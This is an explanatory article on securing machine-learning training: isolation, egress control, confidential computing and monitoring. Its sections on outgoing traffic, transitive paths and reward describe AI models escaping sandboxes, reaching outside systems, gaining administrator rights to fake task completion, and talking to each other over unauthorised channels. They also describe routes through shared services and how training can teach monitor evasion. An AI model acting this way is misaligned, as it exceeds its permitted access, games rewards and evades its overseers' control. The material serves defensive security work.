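# Securing the training of machine-learning models: isolation, integrity checks and privacy-preserving methods

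## What a training environment contains and who might attack it

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer works through many examples and adjusts the parameters a little after each batch. For a large language model, which learns to predict text, this takes trillions of words, hundreds or thousands of processors running for weeks, a lot of software from outside suppliers, and staff whose accounts give access to all of it. Training security protects these things against people who would steal, alter or disable them. A related field, privacy-preserving machine learning, limits what anyone can learn about the people whose records were used to train a model.

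The *training environment* is the machines, networks, software, data stores and accounts that a developer uses to train and test a model before release. A *threat model* describes who might attack that environment, what they can reach and what they want. Every safeguard assumes a particular threat model. For example, a locked server room does not protect against a doctored web page in the training data, and disk encryption does not prevent a finished model from outputting someone's medical record to a customer.

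### One model, from raw data to released weights

Even developers who release a model's weights usually withhold the data and code used to produce them. Apertus, a family of language models from Swiss public institutions, is an exception. *Apertus 1.5*, by Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), documents the latest version in enough detail to follow its 70-billion-parameter model through every stage, including the mishaps. That model started from the weights of Apertus 1.0, which the project had trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and was trained on about 2 trillion more. *Olmo 3*, by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), covers an open model from the Allen Institute for AI and describes more fully how raw web text was cleaned.

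Collection is the stage with the most contact with the outside world. Crawlers and download scripts fetch pages, documents, images and recordings, which the project stores with their web addresses and licences where it can. Many image collections contain only lists of web addresses, so the Apertus scripts had to contact a huge range of sites, a few of them on security blacklists. The scripts tried repeatedly to reach those few, so internet providers blacklisted an outgoing network address that unrelated scientific projects at the same computing centre also used. Data engineers have access at this stage, and anyone who can publish a web page has a weaker form of access, because the scripts may copy its contents.

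Cleaning removes most of the raw data. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents. Filtering for length, spam, repetition and language left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. For a separate pool of academic PDFs, they used one language model to flag personal information and another to classify documents by type, then dropped 4.9% of the pool based on the results. The Apertus team also strips personal information from text, and it excludes pages whose owners have opted out, even from crawls that predate the opt-out. A final script converts the remaining text into tokens. Access controls can be loose at this stage. The Apertus corpus was stored in various people's personal directories, with no single list of what belonged to it.

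Pretraining, the longest stage, repeats one operation hundreds of thousands of times. The software takes a batch of text, has the model predict each next token, and computes a number, the loss L, that is high when the predictions are bad. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives for each parameter how fast L would rise if that parameter rose slightly. A *gradient step* moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction:

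w_new = w_old − η · ∇L(w_old)

Here w stands for all the parameters, and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the step size. With η = 0.0006, a parameter at 0.5000 whose gradient is 2 moves to 0.4988. Real optimisers refine this with running averages of earlier gradients. The larger Olmo 3 model was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of about 8 million, which took between 650,000 and 700,000 steps. Each step spreads the influence of its batch across billions of parameters, so nobody can simply look up a given document's contribution in the finished weights.

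The Apertus run used 512 nodes of Alps, a supercomputer whose main partition has 10,752 Nvidia processors, four to a node, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026). The training program ran in containers, which bundle a program with the libraries it needs. The team built them from Nvidia's container images and added its own patches. Both the training team and administrators had access. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) operates Alps, according to *Apertus* (2025), the report on the first version. During the project, the machine also served other users, and its operating system and processor drivers were upgraded. CSCS is a partner in Apertus and had no evident motive to interfere, but it was in the same position as a commercial cloud company hosting a customer's training run.

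Runs of this length are interrupted. Scheduling windows and failures split the first three phases of the 70-billion-parameter model's pretraining into 101 segments. Each new segment resumes from a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model's parameters, usually together with the optimiser's running averages. For this model, a full checkpoint takes about 1.2 terabytes, and one without the optimiser's data takes 132 gigabytes. A thief would need only the smaller file to run the model, and it fits on an ordinary portable drive.

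Fine-tuning then teaches the model to behave as an assistant. The Apertus set has about 3.7 million examples, including some answers generated by other developers' models. Only about 16,000 of the examples teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, although later stages train this behavior further. A few thousand altered records would be a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus, but they could make up a large share of a refusal set of that size.

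In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this, the environment must store test cases and reference answers as well as text. In the training run by Xu and colleagues, about 37,000 of the 349,300 prompts were programming problems. The model wrote code for these, and a sandbox, a closed-off place for running code, ran it against tests on a separate cluster from the training machines. The last stage trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, which another developer's model had scored.

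A month before the official release, 15 outside organisations, with roughly 50 engineers and experts between them, were given access to the weights for testing. The project then published the weights and major intermediate checkpoints on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, behind a form that records agreement to a use policy. By contrast, a company that sells a model's answers through an interface keeps the weights secret and must protect them for as long as the model has value.

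Such a company's environment contains much the same things under other names. Hawkins, who works on an IBM team that tests clients' systems by attacking them, lists them in *Becoming the trainer*: notebooks (documents in which staff write and run code), rented machines, a store for the output of each experiment and a registry of the best models. The notebooks and rented machines can also contain passwords for the other components, so they are worth attacking even when they hold no weights.

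### Hashes and signatures

Many parties handle files between collection and release, and two tools from cryptography help to tell whether the files have changed. A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint that a fixed procedure computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and the procedures are designed so that nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same one. Under SHA-256, a common procedure, the text "hello" gives a hash that begins 2cf24dba. Changing the first byte to make "Hello" gives a hash that begins 185f8db3, with no visible relation to the first. Changing one byte in a terabyte of training data would also give a hash with no visible relation to the original.

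Someone who can replace a dataset can often replace the hash stored beside it. A *digital signature* can reveal the change. The signer computes it from the hash and a private key, which is a secret number, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits both the file and the signer. The check assumes that the private key has stayed private and that the checker has the right public key, and it doesn't show whether the content is any good. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), issued with partner agencies in four countries, recommends signing the original dataset and having each revision signed by whoever made it.

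### What security means for a training run

Security specialists classify harms by which of three properties they violate. *Confidentiality* means that only authorised people can read the data, code and weights; copying a checkpoint without permission breaches it. *Integrity* means that nobody has changed data, code or results without authorisation. *Availability* means that authorised people can use the data and machines when they need to; an attacker who deletes the checkpoints destroys it. The definition of integrity that the NSA adopts also covers how far data "can be trusted" because of its origin. The narrower sense is more useful here because it separates whether someone altered a dataset from whether the dataset was sound to begin with.

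Reliability concerns accidents, which are common in large runs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an operational study of a 504-processor cluster, cites a run on 16,000 processors with 419 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. On Alps, an automatic clean-up deleted parts of the tokenised Apertus corpus, which the team could regenerate from its scripts. A more serious accident happened when the team launched its smaller, 8-billion-parameter model. The launch scripts found only part of the scattered corpus and silently left out the best English web text, the mathematics and the code. The model's performance on text got worse, and the team, which had also set the learning rate too high, discarded the run and started again.

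A saboteur with access to the same directories could have done this. The defender can assume less about a saboteur than about a failing disk, because a saboteur can study the checks, choose a change that passes them, and alter the backup too. Good reliability practice, such as keeping a complete list of datasets with their hashes, therefore helps security but is not enough for it.

Data confidentiality is also distinct from the privacy of the people in the data. All of Apertus's training data is public, so the project has no secret data to protect. It still removes personal information, and it leaves a random subset of tokens out of the prediction targets during pretraining so that the model does not memorize passages. A chip maker that trains on its own designs is the opposite case, because it needs secrecy but may have no personal data. A hospital needs both confidentiality and privacy.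 Encrypting its records keeps thieves from reading them, but a model trained on those records may still reveal something about a patient to whoever uses it.

### Seven possible adversaries

An outside intruder must first gain access. In the attacks that Hawkins describes, the intruder does this with valid credentials, which might come from phishing, a shared drive or a public code repository. The intruder then uses those credentials to get others, until the intruder can copy a model or replace it with a doctored one.

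Insiders already have access to the training environment. Xu and colleagues credit more than a hundred people as core team members or contributors, though presumably not all of them needed the cluster. An insider may act from malice, for money or under pressure, and an intruder with a stolen account looks much like an insider. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), who describe *Atlas*, an Intel Labs framework for recording how a model was made, also count the model's producer as an adversary, since a developer may misstate its data to a regulator or customer. Such a producer is an insider with the whole organisation's authority, and only evidence that outsiders can check will constrain it.

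A software supplier provides the container images, libraries and drivers. Malicious code in a library runs with the permissions of the training job, which has to read the data and write the weights. Even an honest supplier can deliver malicious code if someone has broken into its systems.

A data contributor attacks without entering the training environment. In this method, called data poisoning, the adversary publishes a page or dataset and waits for a developer to collect it. Apertus shows, through an accidental case, that unwanted text in public data can reach a model. Some captions in a public image dataset still contained fragments of the instructions given to the program that wrote them. Aggregate checks missed the fragments, and the pretrained model occasionally reproduced them.

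A cloud operator controls the hardware and software that the training job runs on, and can ordinarily read the job's memory. Spoczynski and colleagues consider an operator that poisons the data and one that shortens or skips training steps to save money.

A recipient of the finished model has exactly the access that the developer meant to give, so passwords and firewalls offer no protection against this attacker. The recipient may query the model to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or to recover the text of the record. Someone who holds the weights can do this offline and without limit. *Atlas* treats model users as trusted and puts such attacks out of scope, which is reasonable for a system that tracks where models come from. In work on training-data privacy, however, the recipient is the main adversary.

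Finally, the model itself could attack the environment if it can run code during training. This doesn't depend on whether the model has intentions, because reinforcement learning reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, and a program that tampers with its tests can score well. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI paused its frontier training efforts in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes sandboxed containment as the company's safeguard for models still under research.

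The table shows how much seven types of safeguard help against these adversaries. Isolation limits what a workload can read, change or contact. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area whose memory the machine's operator is not meant to read. Code checks and data checks cover both alteration and harmful content. Run evidence is proof of how the training went. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the distribution of an algorithm's outputs. In federated learning, the data stays with its holders. "Main" means the safeguard is a principal defence, "part" means it helps in some cases, and a dash means it does little by itself.

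| Adversary | Isolation | TEE | Code checks | Data checks | Run evidence | DP | Federated learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside intruder | main | part | part | part | part | part | part |
| Insider | main | part | part | part | part | part | part |
| Software supplier | part | – | main | – | part | – | – |
| Data contributor | – | – | – | main | – | part | – |
| Cloud operator | – | main | – | part | main | – | part |
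| Recipient of the model | – | – | – | part | – | main | – |
| The model itself | main | – | – | – | – | – | – |

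## Isolating the training workload

Most adversaries in a training environment do damage by running a program or taking over one that is already running. Isolation limits what a program can do, whoever controls it. A *workload* is a program, or a group of programs, doing one job. How isolated a workload is depends on what it can read, change and contact.

Under the principle of *least privilege*, each workload gets only the access its job requires, so access should differ between workloads, even within one project. The Apertus training job had to read the tokenised text and the latest checkpoint, write new checkpoints and logs, and exchange gradients with hundreds of other nodes. It did not need to alter the text or open web pages. The download scripts needed access to the web but not the checkpoints. The sandbox for model-written code needed the code, the tests, some scratch space and a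 way to return a score.

These permissions are more dangerous in combination, because a workload can send secret data such as the weights to a thief only if it can both read the data and connect to the network. A workload with both permissions could send out the 132-gigabyte Apertus checkpoint in under two minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link.

Isolation protects everything outside the training workload from the code running inside it. Trusted execution environments are designed to protect the workload from the machine's owner, against whom isolation does little. A compromised software package is still unsafe to run in an isolated workload, though isolation can limit how far the damage spreads.

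### Six kinds of boundary

Most software boundaries depend on the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. To use files, devices or the network, a program normally has to send the kernel requests called system calls. Linux has more than 300 kinds. A flaw in how the kernel handles one of them may let a program take over the whole machine, so a boundary is stronger when fewer of the workload's requests reach the host's kernel.

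An ordinary *process* (a running program) has its own memory, which other processes cannot normally read, but it shares nearly everything else with the host. It can read and change whatever the account that started it can, and it uses the host's network connection.

A *container* is one or more processes that the kernel gives a restricted view of the machine. The processes have their own file tree and network interface, and a cap on memory and processor time. Containers start in a fraction of a second and run at close to full speed. Developers like to package software in them, as the Apertus team did. But every container on a machine uses the host's kernel, so a single kernel flaw can expose them all.

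A *user-space kernel* puts a substitute kernel between the program and the real one. The best-known example is gVisor, an open-source system from Google. It runs with few privileges, answers most of the program's system calls itself, and passes only a narrow set of requests to the host. Programs that mainly do arithmetic lose little speed, but those that open many small files can slow down a lot, and some software fails because gVisor does not support every system call. This kind of sandbox is widely used. For example, when the blogger pncnmnp had ChatGPT print the start-up messages of the container in which it runs code, the log began with "Starting gVisor".

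A *virtual machine* has its own complete kernel. A program called a hypervisor separates it from the physical server, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in that kernel gains control of only that virtual machine. Older virtual machines started slowly because they imitated a whole computer, including unused devices. A *microVM* leaves out most of those devices. Amazon designed Firecracker, its open-source microVM software, to start a microVM in about an eighth of a second with under 5 megabytes of overhead, apart from the microVM's own memory. A microVM still shares the hypervisor and the physical processor with the server's other virtual machines.

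Abhishek Bhardwaj of OpenAI argued for microVMs over containers and gVisor in a conference talk that The Stack reported on. According to the talk notes from AI Engineer (2026), he started from the premise that code written by a model is untrusted. Even without malicious intent, an overzealous model might try to get administrator control of the machine to finish its task.

A *dedicated cluster* is a separate group of machines for one kind of work. Its workloads do not share a kernel, hypervisor or processor with the rest of the company, but they often still share the sign-in system, the administrators and some of the network. An *air gap* removes the network connection, so data and software go in and out on physical media, which can carry malware. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, probably reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz on removable drives.

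| Boundary | What the workload still shares | Cost in speed | Cost in convenience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process | Kernel, files open to the account, network, hardware | None | None |
| Container | Kernel, hardware | Very small | Small; needs a packaged image |
| User-space kernel | A narrow part of the host kernel, hardware | Small for arithmetic, large for heavy file or network use | Some software does not run |
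| MicroVM | Hypervisor, hardware | Small; each guest needs memory for its own kernel | Harder to attach accelerators and special devices |
| Dedicated cluster | Often sign-in systems, administrators, parts of the network | None while running, but machines may stand idle | Duplicate services, copying of data |
| Air gap | People, physical media, suppliers | None while running, but slow transfers in and out | Updates by hand, no remote work, no online services |

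Developers can put one isolation boundary inside another. *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, describes OpenAI's Linux setup as a restricted container inside a microVM. The container limits which files and processes the program can touch. A program that gets past those limits is still inside the microVM, which has its own kernel, and does not yet control the physical server.

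The best boundary also depends on which part of training it surrounds. The job that adjusts the parameters usually needs direct access to hundreds of accelerators and a very fast network between them, so developers tend to isolate the whole cluster. The code that a model writes during reinforcement learning is less trustworthy than that job, but it usually needs only ordinary processors for a short time, so a developer can run each program in its own microVM.

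### Controlling outgoing traffic

Even in a perfect sandbox, a workload with an open network connection can send out anything it can read and attack anything it can reach. There are two basic ways to restrict *egress*, the traffic that leaves an environment. A blocklist blocks listed destinations and permits the rest, so it works poorly against an adversary who can rent a new address in minutes. *Deny by default* blocks everything except a short list of approved destinations.

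Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began a security effort in April 2026. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, required internal services to verify one another's identity before communicating, and retired some shared services.

A good approved list specifies the permitted actions as well as the addresses. A site that offers useful downloads may also accept uploads, and a rule that approves both lets data out. If a workload needs only one file, staff can fetch and check it, then supply a copy so that the workload never connects to the site. Access to passwords and keys should be limited too. For cybersecurity tests, Anthropic recommends that the sandbox connect only to the interface of the model under test, and that the keys to that interface be stored outside the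 sandbox.

If the only firewall runs on the machine that hosts the sandbox, a workload that takes over the machine can rewrite the firewall's rules. A second firewall at the edge of the cluster, on separate equipment and under separate accounts, would still block the traffic. However, two controls with a common weakness can provide little more protection than one. Suppose each firewall has a 1 in 100 chance of failing against a given attack. If the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. If one faulty settings file controls both, they fail together 1 time in 100. These figures are only illustrative, since real failure rates are unknown.

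On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. An outside tester's environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although the models' instructions said they had no access. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the environment's configuration. It now asks testers to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no access may be false.

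### Routes through permitted services

Blocking direct connections still leaves indirect ones. A *transitive path* is a route out through a shared service that the workload has permission to use. Suppose that sandbox S may contact an internal file service F, and that F may contact the internet, I, to fetch new files. The permitted connections are:

S → F and F → I

The sandbox has no direct internet access, but it is still connected indirectly through the file server. If the server only hands out files that staff have already chosen, the sandbox gains very little from this connection. But if a bad setting or an unknown flaw lets the sandbox control the server, it may gain all the access that the server has.

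Isolation therefore depends on every chain of connections leading out of the sandbox, and "no direct internet access" rules out only a direct connection. A cluster with 20 shared services, each with 5 outside connections, has 100 two-step paths, none of which appears in the sandbox's own list of rules. Longer paths can run through cloud accounts, private links to partner networks, or a storage folder that a better-connected machine reads.

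In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got out through a shared internal service and reached outside systems. Fortune (2026) reported that these belonged to the model-sharing company Hugging Face and four unnamed services. OpenAI (2026) had stated that the test environment gave the models no direct internet access. This was accurate, but OpenAI's later technical report acknowledges that the restriction was insufficient because shared services and other connected systems could provide indirect paths out. The Stack similarly observed that OpenAI's engineers had been strengthening the sandbox while nobody paid enough attention to a vulnerable connection across the perimeter.

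A developer can close a transitive path by removing the service, cutting its outside connections, or giving each workload a separate copy. Any of these is safer than relying on the service to have no flaws. Separate copies also prevent workloads from passing information to each other through a shared service, which they can do if many of them can write to it, even when it has no route to the internet.

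### What OpenAI changed

As initial emergency measures, OpenAI required every workload in the affected research system to run in a microVM, at first blocked all outbound access from those workloads, and removed the shared service. The plan in its technical report assumes that an attacker may compromise any single workload, service or machine, including through undiscovered flaws.

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code from models to run inside virtual machines, with separate layers of network isolation at the sandbox and in the wider cluster. Additional controls are meant to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network limits or opening a new route. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that remain reachable, and has reduced the number of accounts with permanent privileges.

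The company is building tools that use its own models to regularly attack these boundaries. A one-off inspection is not enough because environments change every week, and a harmless-looking change in one system can open a route in another.

These measures did not prevent another failure. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that an in-house model got online during a training run on 20 September. OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days, until 1 October. On 23 October, it described the next version of its defences in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The main change was to replace live web access with a cached copy of the web in all frontier training.

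To make the copy, OpenAI saves a large number of real pages and builds a search index over them. Models can then practise searching, browsing and operating a computer with real content. The workload can still read much of the web but can no longer change or contact it, so it cannot, for example, submit a form on a real site or try a leaked password. However, the copy goes out of date, and a model cannot use it to learn how a live service responds. The copy can also contain answers to the training tasks, so the developer still has to decide what a workload may read.

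A "cached" web page may come from a fixed copy that never fetches anything and so provides no path to the live site. Many caches, however, fetch a page from the live site when they do not already hold it, which makes the cache itself a transitive path. OpenAI's earlier plan allowed live fetching for some lower-risk research, case by case.

OpenAI then had teams of its strongest models attack the new arrangement, using hundreds of billions of tokens. They found flaws, including ways to escape microVMs and to pass signals between tasks meant to be separate. OpenAI sent fixes to the Linux kernel and several open-source sandbox projects, including gVisor. It reported that the models found no easy escape that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to find flaws it does not yet know about. The exercise is good evidence against weaknesses that those models could find with that budget,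 but weaker evidence about how the arrangement would hold up against a more capable model.

### Why OpenAI still watches the workload

OpenAI has not achieved full isolation and says that it is not yet possible. Training and test runs still need some outside links, both to operate and to let staff monitor them. According to 虎嗅网, these links carry performance measurements, logs and sign-in checks. If a developer cut them, nobody would know that a run had gone wrong until someone visited the machines. Links used for monitoring need protection like any other channel out of the environment.

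The July incident also showed that the value of monitoring depends on how staff respond to alerts. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research environment, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. The intrusion at Hugging Face occurred between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected the suspicious internal activity on 19 July. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion.

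OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system in which small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors surfacing a problem. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. If both steps took the full time, the activity could continue for about an hour before being paused.

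By November, OpenAI had added faster ways to stop jobs. A job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a separate mechanism for research jobs halts the model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that the company also extended monitoring to every internal use of models that involves tools, because the July incident had shown that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

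These measures have delayed OpenAI's research and increased its computing needs. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, separate from the 11-day pause in September. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other workloads were waiting to move to the new environments. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but didn't give a figure for the cost. It reported that monitoring requires additional compute equal to roughly 20% of that used for the monitored inference (running a model to produce output), although the proportion varies a lot between workloads.

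Anthropic's measures mostly took up staff and training time. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. After the July incidents, it also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. On 9 October it cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions during tests and internal use. Anthropic's August guidance had still allowed for some evaluations with internet access. The October rule covers evaluations, while OpenAI's rule of the same month covers frontier training.

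### When leaving the environment earns a reward

Weak isolation can also harm the model during reinforcement learning. If the scoring program checks only the final answer, a model that left its environment to find the answer gets the same score as one that worked it out.

The effect is strongest when a task cannot be solved as intended. In a common method, the model makes N attempts at a task, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average:

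update = (1/N) · Σ (r_i − r̄) · ∇ log π(y_i)

Here y_i is the i-th attempt, r_i its reward and r̄ the average reward. The last term is the direction in parameter space that makes y_i more probable, where π(y_i) is the probability the model gives to it. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at an impossible task. Two get the answer by leaving the environment and earn a reward of 1, while the other 98 earn 0. The average is 0.02, so the two escapes get a weight of +0.98 each and the other attempts get −0.02 each. The update therefore makes leaving the environment more likely. In a sealed environment, all 100 attempts would earn 0, every weight would be 0, and the model would learn nothing from the task.

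OpenAI found cases like this when it reviewed the training of the models involved in the July activity. In one task, a model had to give a post on a practice website an exact time, but the interface had no way to set it. The model gained administrator rights in its environment, changed the time and received the reward. In another case, a model was supposed to recreate a hidden program from its behaviour. It gained access to the original, copied it and also received the reward. The rate of such out-of-bounds probing rose during one of the training runs. Reinforcement would produce such an increase, though a model that is becoming more capable might also probe more successfully for other reasons. The research model behind most of the July activity had also trained during a period when the environment had an unintended route to the internet.

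Impossible tasks seem to have been a large part of the problem. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (about 22%) in the cybersecurity evaluation from which the models escaped. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that models discussed with each other over an unauthorised channel.

To test the wider idea, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real reinforcement learning environments that allowed cheating, then placed it in simulated cybersecurity scenarios. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to others. Several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly, and neither did the same model before this training, so the training probably caused the change. But Anthropic chose the environments because they allowed cheating of any kind, so the result does not show how much harm comes from leaky isolation in particular.

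Sealing the training environment doesn't stop a model from cheating inside it, for example by tampering with its tests. Anthropic therefore asks testers to confirm that each task is solvable. During a month-long freeze in April 2026, it flagged over 10% of its production training environments for faults and reinstated them only after fixing them.

If training penalises only the escapes that a monitor catches, the ones it misses keep their reward, and the model may learn to avoid the monitor. When Anthropic adapted its escape detector for use in training, it changed the design to avoid creating this incentive.

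### RAND's security levels

How much isolation is enough depends on the attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, RAND, 2024) sets out the most widely used scale, which has five security levels. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop from stealing a model's weights.

| Level | Attacker that the developer can probably stop |
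| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-level hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

RAND models an SL1 attacker as one person with a few days and up to $1,000, and an SL5 attacker as about 1,000 experts with years to work, up to $1 billion and a state's existing infrastructure.

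For SL5, Nevo and colleagues call for completely isolated networks for training and research that uses the weights. They also call for special hardware that holds the weights and releases only the model's answers, and physical limits on how fast data can leave. A speed limit is useful because weights are much larger than answers. At 1 megabit per second, the 132-gigabyte Apertus checkpoint would take about 12 days to copy, which gives the defender time to notice. Nevo and colleagues expected these measures to take years to develop, probably with help from government security agencies. Since 2025, the SL5 Task Force has been working out how a developer could meet SL5 in practice.

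The RAND scale measures protection against theft, so a high level does not by itself show that a developer can contain its own model. Isolated networks help prevent theft and contain the model. But a limit on transfer speed that makes stealing 132 gigabytes impractical would hardly slow down a model attacking another system, because the commands for an attack may be only a few kilobytes.

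## Protecting training from the owner of the machine

Suppose a hospital rents processors from a cloud company to train a model on patient records. The hospital can encrypt the records on disk and as they cross the network. But the processors need the decrypted records for training, and the cloud company could then read them from memory.

A sandbox doesn't help here because it protects the host from the workload, and the hospital needs the opposite. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor protects the workload by encrypting its memory with keys that the operator's software never holds and by blocking that software from changing the memory. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes a TEE as separating the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. The hospital still has to trust someone, but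 much of that trust moves from the cloud company to the chip maker.

Intel's older TEE, SGX, protects a single process. Its successor TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, known as a *confidential virtual machine*, so ordinary training software can run inside with few changes. The industry calls the use of TEEs confidential computing.

### A confidential training job, step by step

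The hospital first encrypts its records with a key it keeps and uploads them to the cloud company's storage. It also prepares a virtual machine image containing the operating system, drivers and training code, and computes the hashes the image should produce.

The job starts with a *measured boot*. On an Intel server, a small program from Intel called the TDX module hashes the starting image when the operator creates the machine. As further components load, the software already running hashes each one and adds the result to a register in protected hardware:

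r_new = H(r_old ‖ H(component))

H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Software can extend the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so a doctored driver cannot erase the record that it was loaded. At this step, the hospital trusts Intel's hardware and firmware to measure correctly.

The machine then produces an *attestation*, a signed statement of what it loaded. The processor computes an authentication code over the measurements and 64 bytes that the virtual machine supplies. A separate Intel program checks the code and signs the result with a key whose certificate chain ends at Intel. The 64 bytes usually include a random number that the hospital just chose, so that the operator cannot reuse an old statement. The hospital has to trust Intel to certify only genuine chips and assume that nobody has extracted a signing key from one.

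The hospital then verifies the statement's signature, checks that the certificates are not on Intel's current revocation list, and compares the measurements and firmware versions with the values it expects. These checks work only if the hospital knows what the measurements stand for. Some cloud companies add their own software layer to the virtual machine, and Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proof of Cloud* that the layer's source code is not always public. When it isn't, the hospital has to trust the cloud company again.

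The connection to the server can also be a weakness. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could divert a connection so that the customer checked a genuine server but encrypted its data for a malicious one. None of the seven ways the researchers tested of tying the attestation to the connection prevented this.

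If the check succeeds, a key server releases the decryption key to the virtual machine. The hospital should run this server itself or have someone independent of the cloud company run it, since whoever controls the server can send the key elsewhere.

Training then runs in protected memory. The operator can still see how long the job takes and how much data it moves. A TEE protects confidentiality and integrity but not availability, so the operator can also switch the job off at any time. Every program inside the virtual machine can read the records, so the hospital must trust its software suppliers as much as it would on its own machines. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues note in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) that attestation covers only the starting configuration, so it would not show that an attacker had exploited a flaw in a machine-learning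 library during the run.

Finally, the training code encrypts the checkpoints and the finished weights with the hospital's key before writing them to the operator's disks. The hospital relies on its own programmers for this step, because if they leave in a debugging log that prints records in plain text, the operator can read it.

### Graphics processors and the links between them

Most large models train on graphics processors (GPUs), which need their own protection. Nvidia's design assumes that an attacker may control all the host's software and tap the wires between chips. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that the design trusts only what is inside the processor packages. A GPU's main memory is inside its package, so data can stay unencrypted there but must be encrypted whenever it leaves the package.

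The hospital must therefore check the GPUs too, and trust Nvidia as well as Intel or AMD. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* explains that the company builds a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture. Nvidia's online service compares the signed reports from the GPU and the main processor with reference values. A customer who uses this service relies on Nvidia for both the evidence and the check.

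Without protection, a GPU reads data directly from the main processor's memory. In confidential mode it cannot, so the main processor encrypts the data and puts it in a shared staging area called a *bounce buffer*. The GPU fetches the data from there and decrypts it. Results return the same way.

How well the links between GPUs are protected depends on the hardware generation. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) explains that the Hopper generation sends data between GPUs unencrypted over Nvidia's NVLink connections. Its design isolates the GPUs as a group and treats the switch that connects them as trusted. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts this traffic and no longer treats the switch as trusted. A hospital that rents an eight-GPU Hopper server is therefore assuming that nobody taps the wires between the GPUs.

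Communication between servers is harder in confidential mode. Network cards in large clusters can normally read GPU memory directly, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that confidential mode blocks this. Data must instead go from the GPU to its server's CPU, then to the other server's CPU, and then to the other GPU, through encrypted channels that each carry about 10 gigabytes per second.

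At two bytes per parameter, the gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes. If eight GPUs each send an eighth of that through their own channel, sending it all once would take roughly 1.75 seconds in confidential mode, compared with about 0.3 seconds at the 55.7 gigabytes per second that Verma and Drean measured without it. The TDISP standard would let GPUs and network cards join the protected area directly and avoid the detour, but it was not yet available on the system that Asad and Grunseid tested.

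### What protection costs in training

Each published measurement on real multi-GPU hardware comes from a single server with eight GPUs. In the table, "full" fine-tuning updates all of a model's parameters, while LoRA updates only a small set of added ones. The last column shows how much longer the same work takes in confidential mode.

| GPUs | Model and type of training | Source | Throughput lost | Extra time |
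| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
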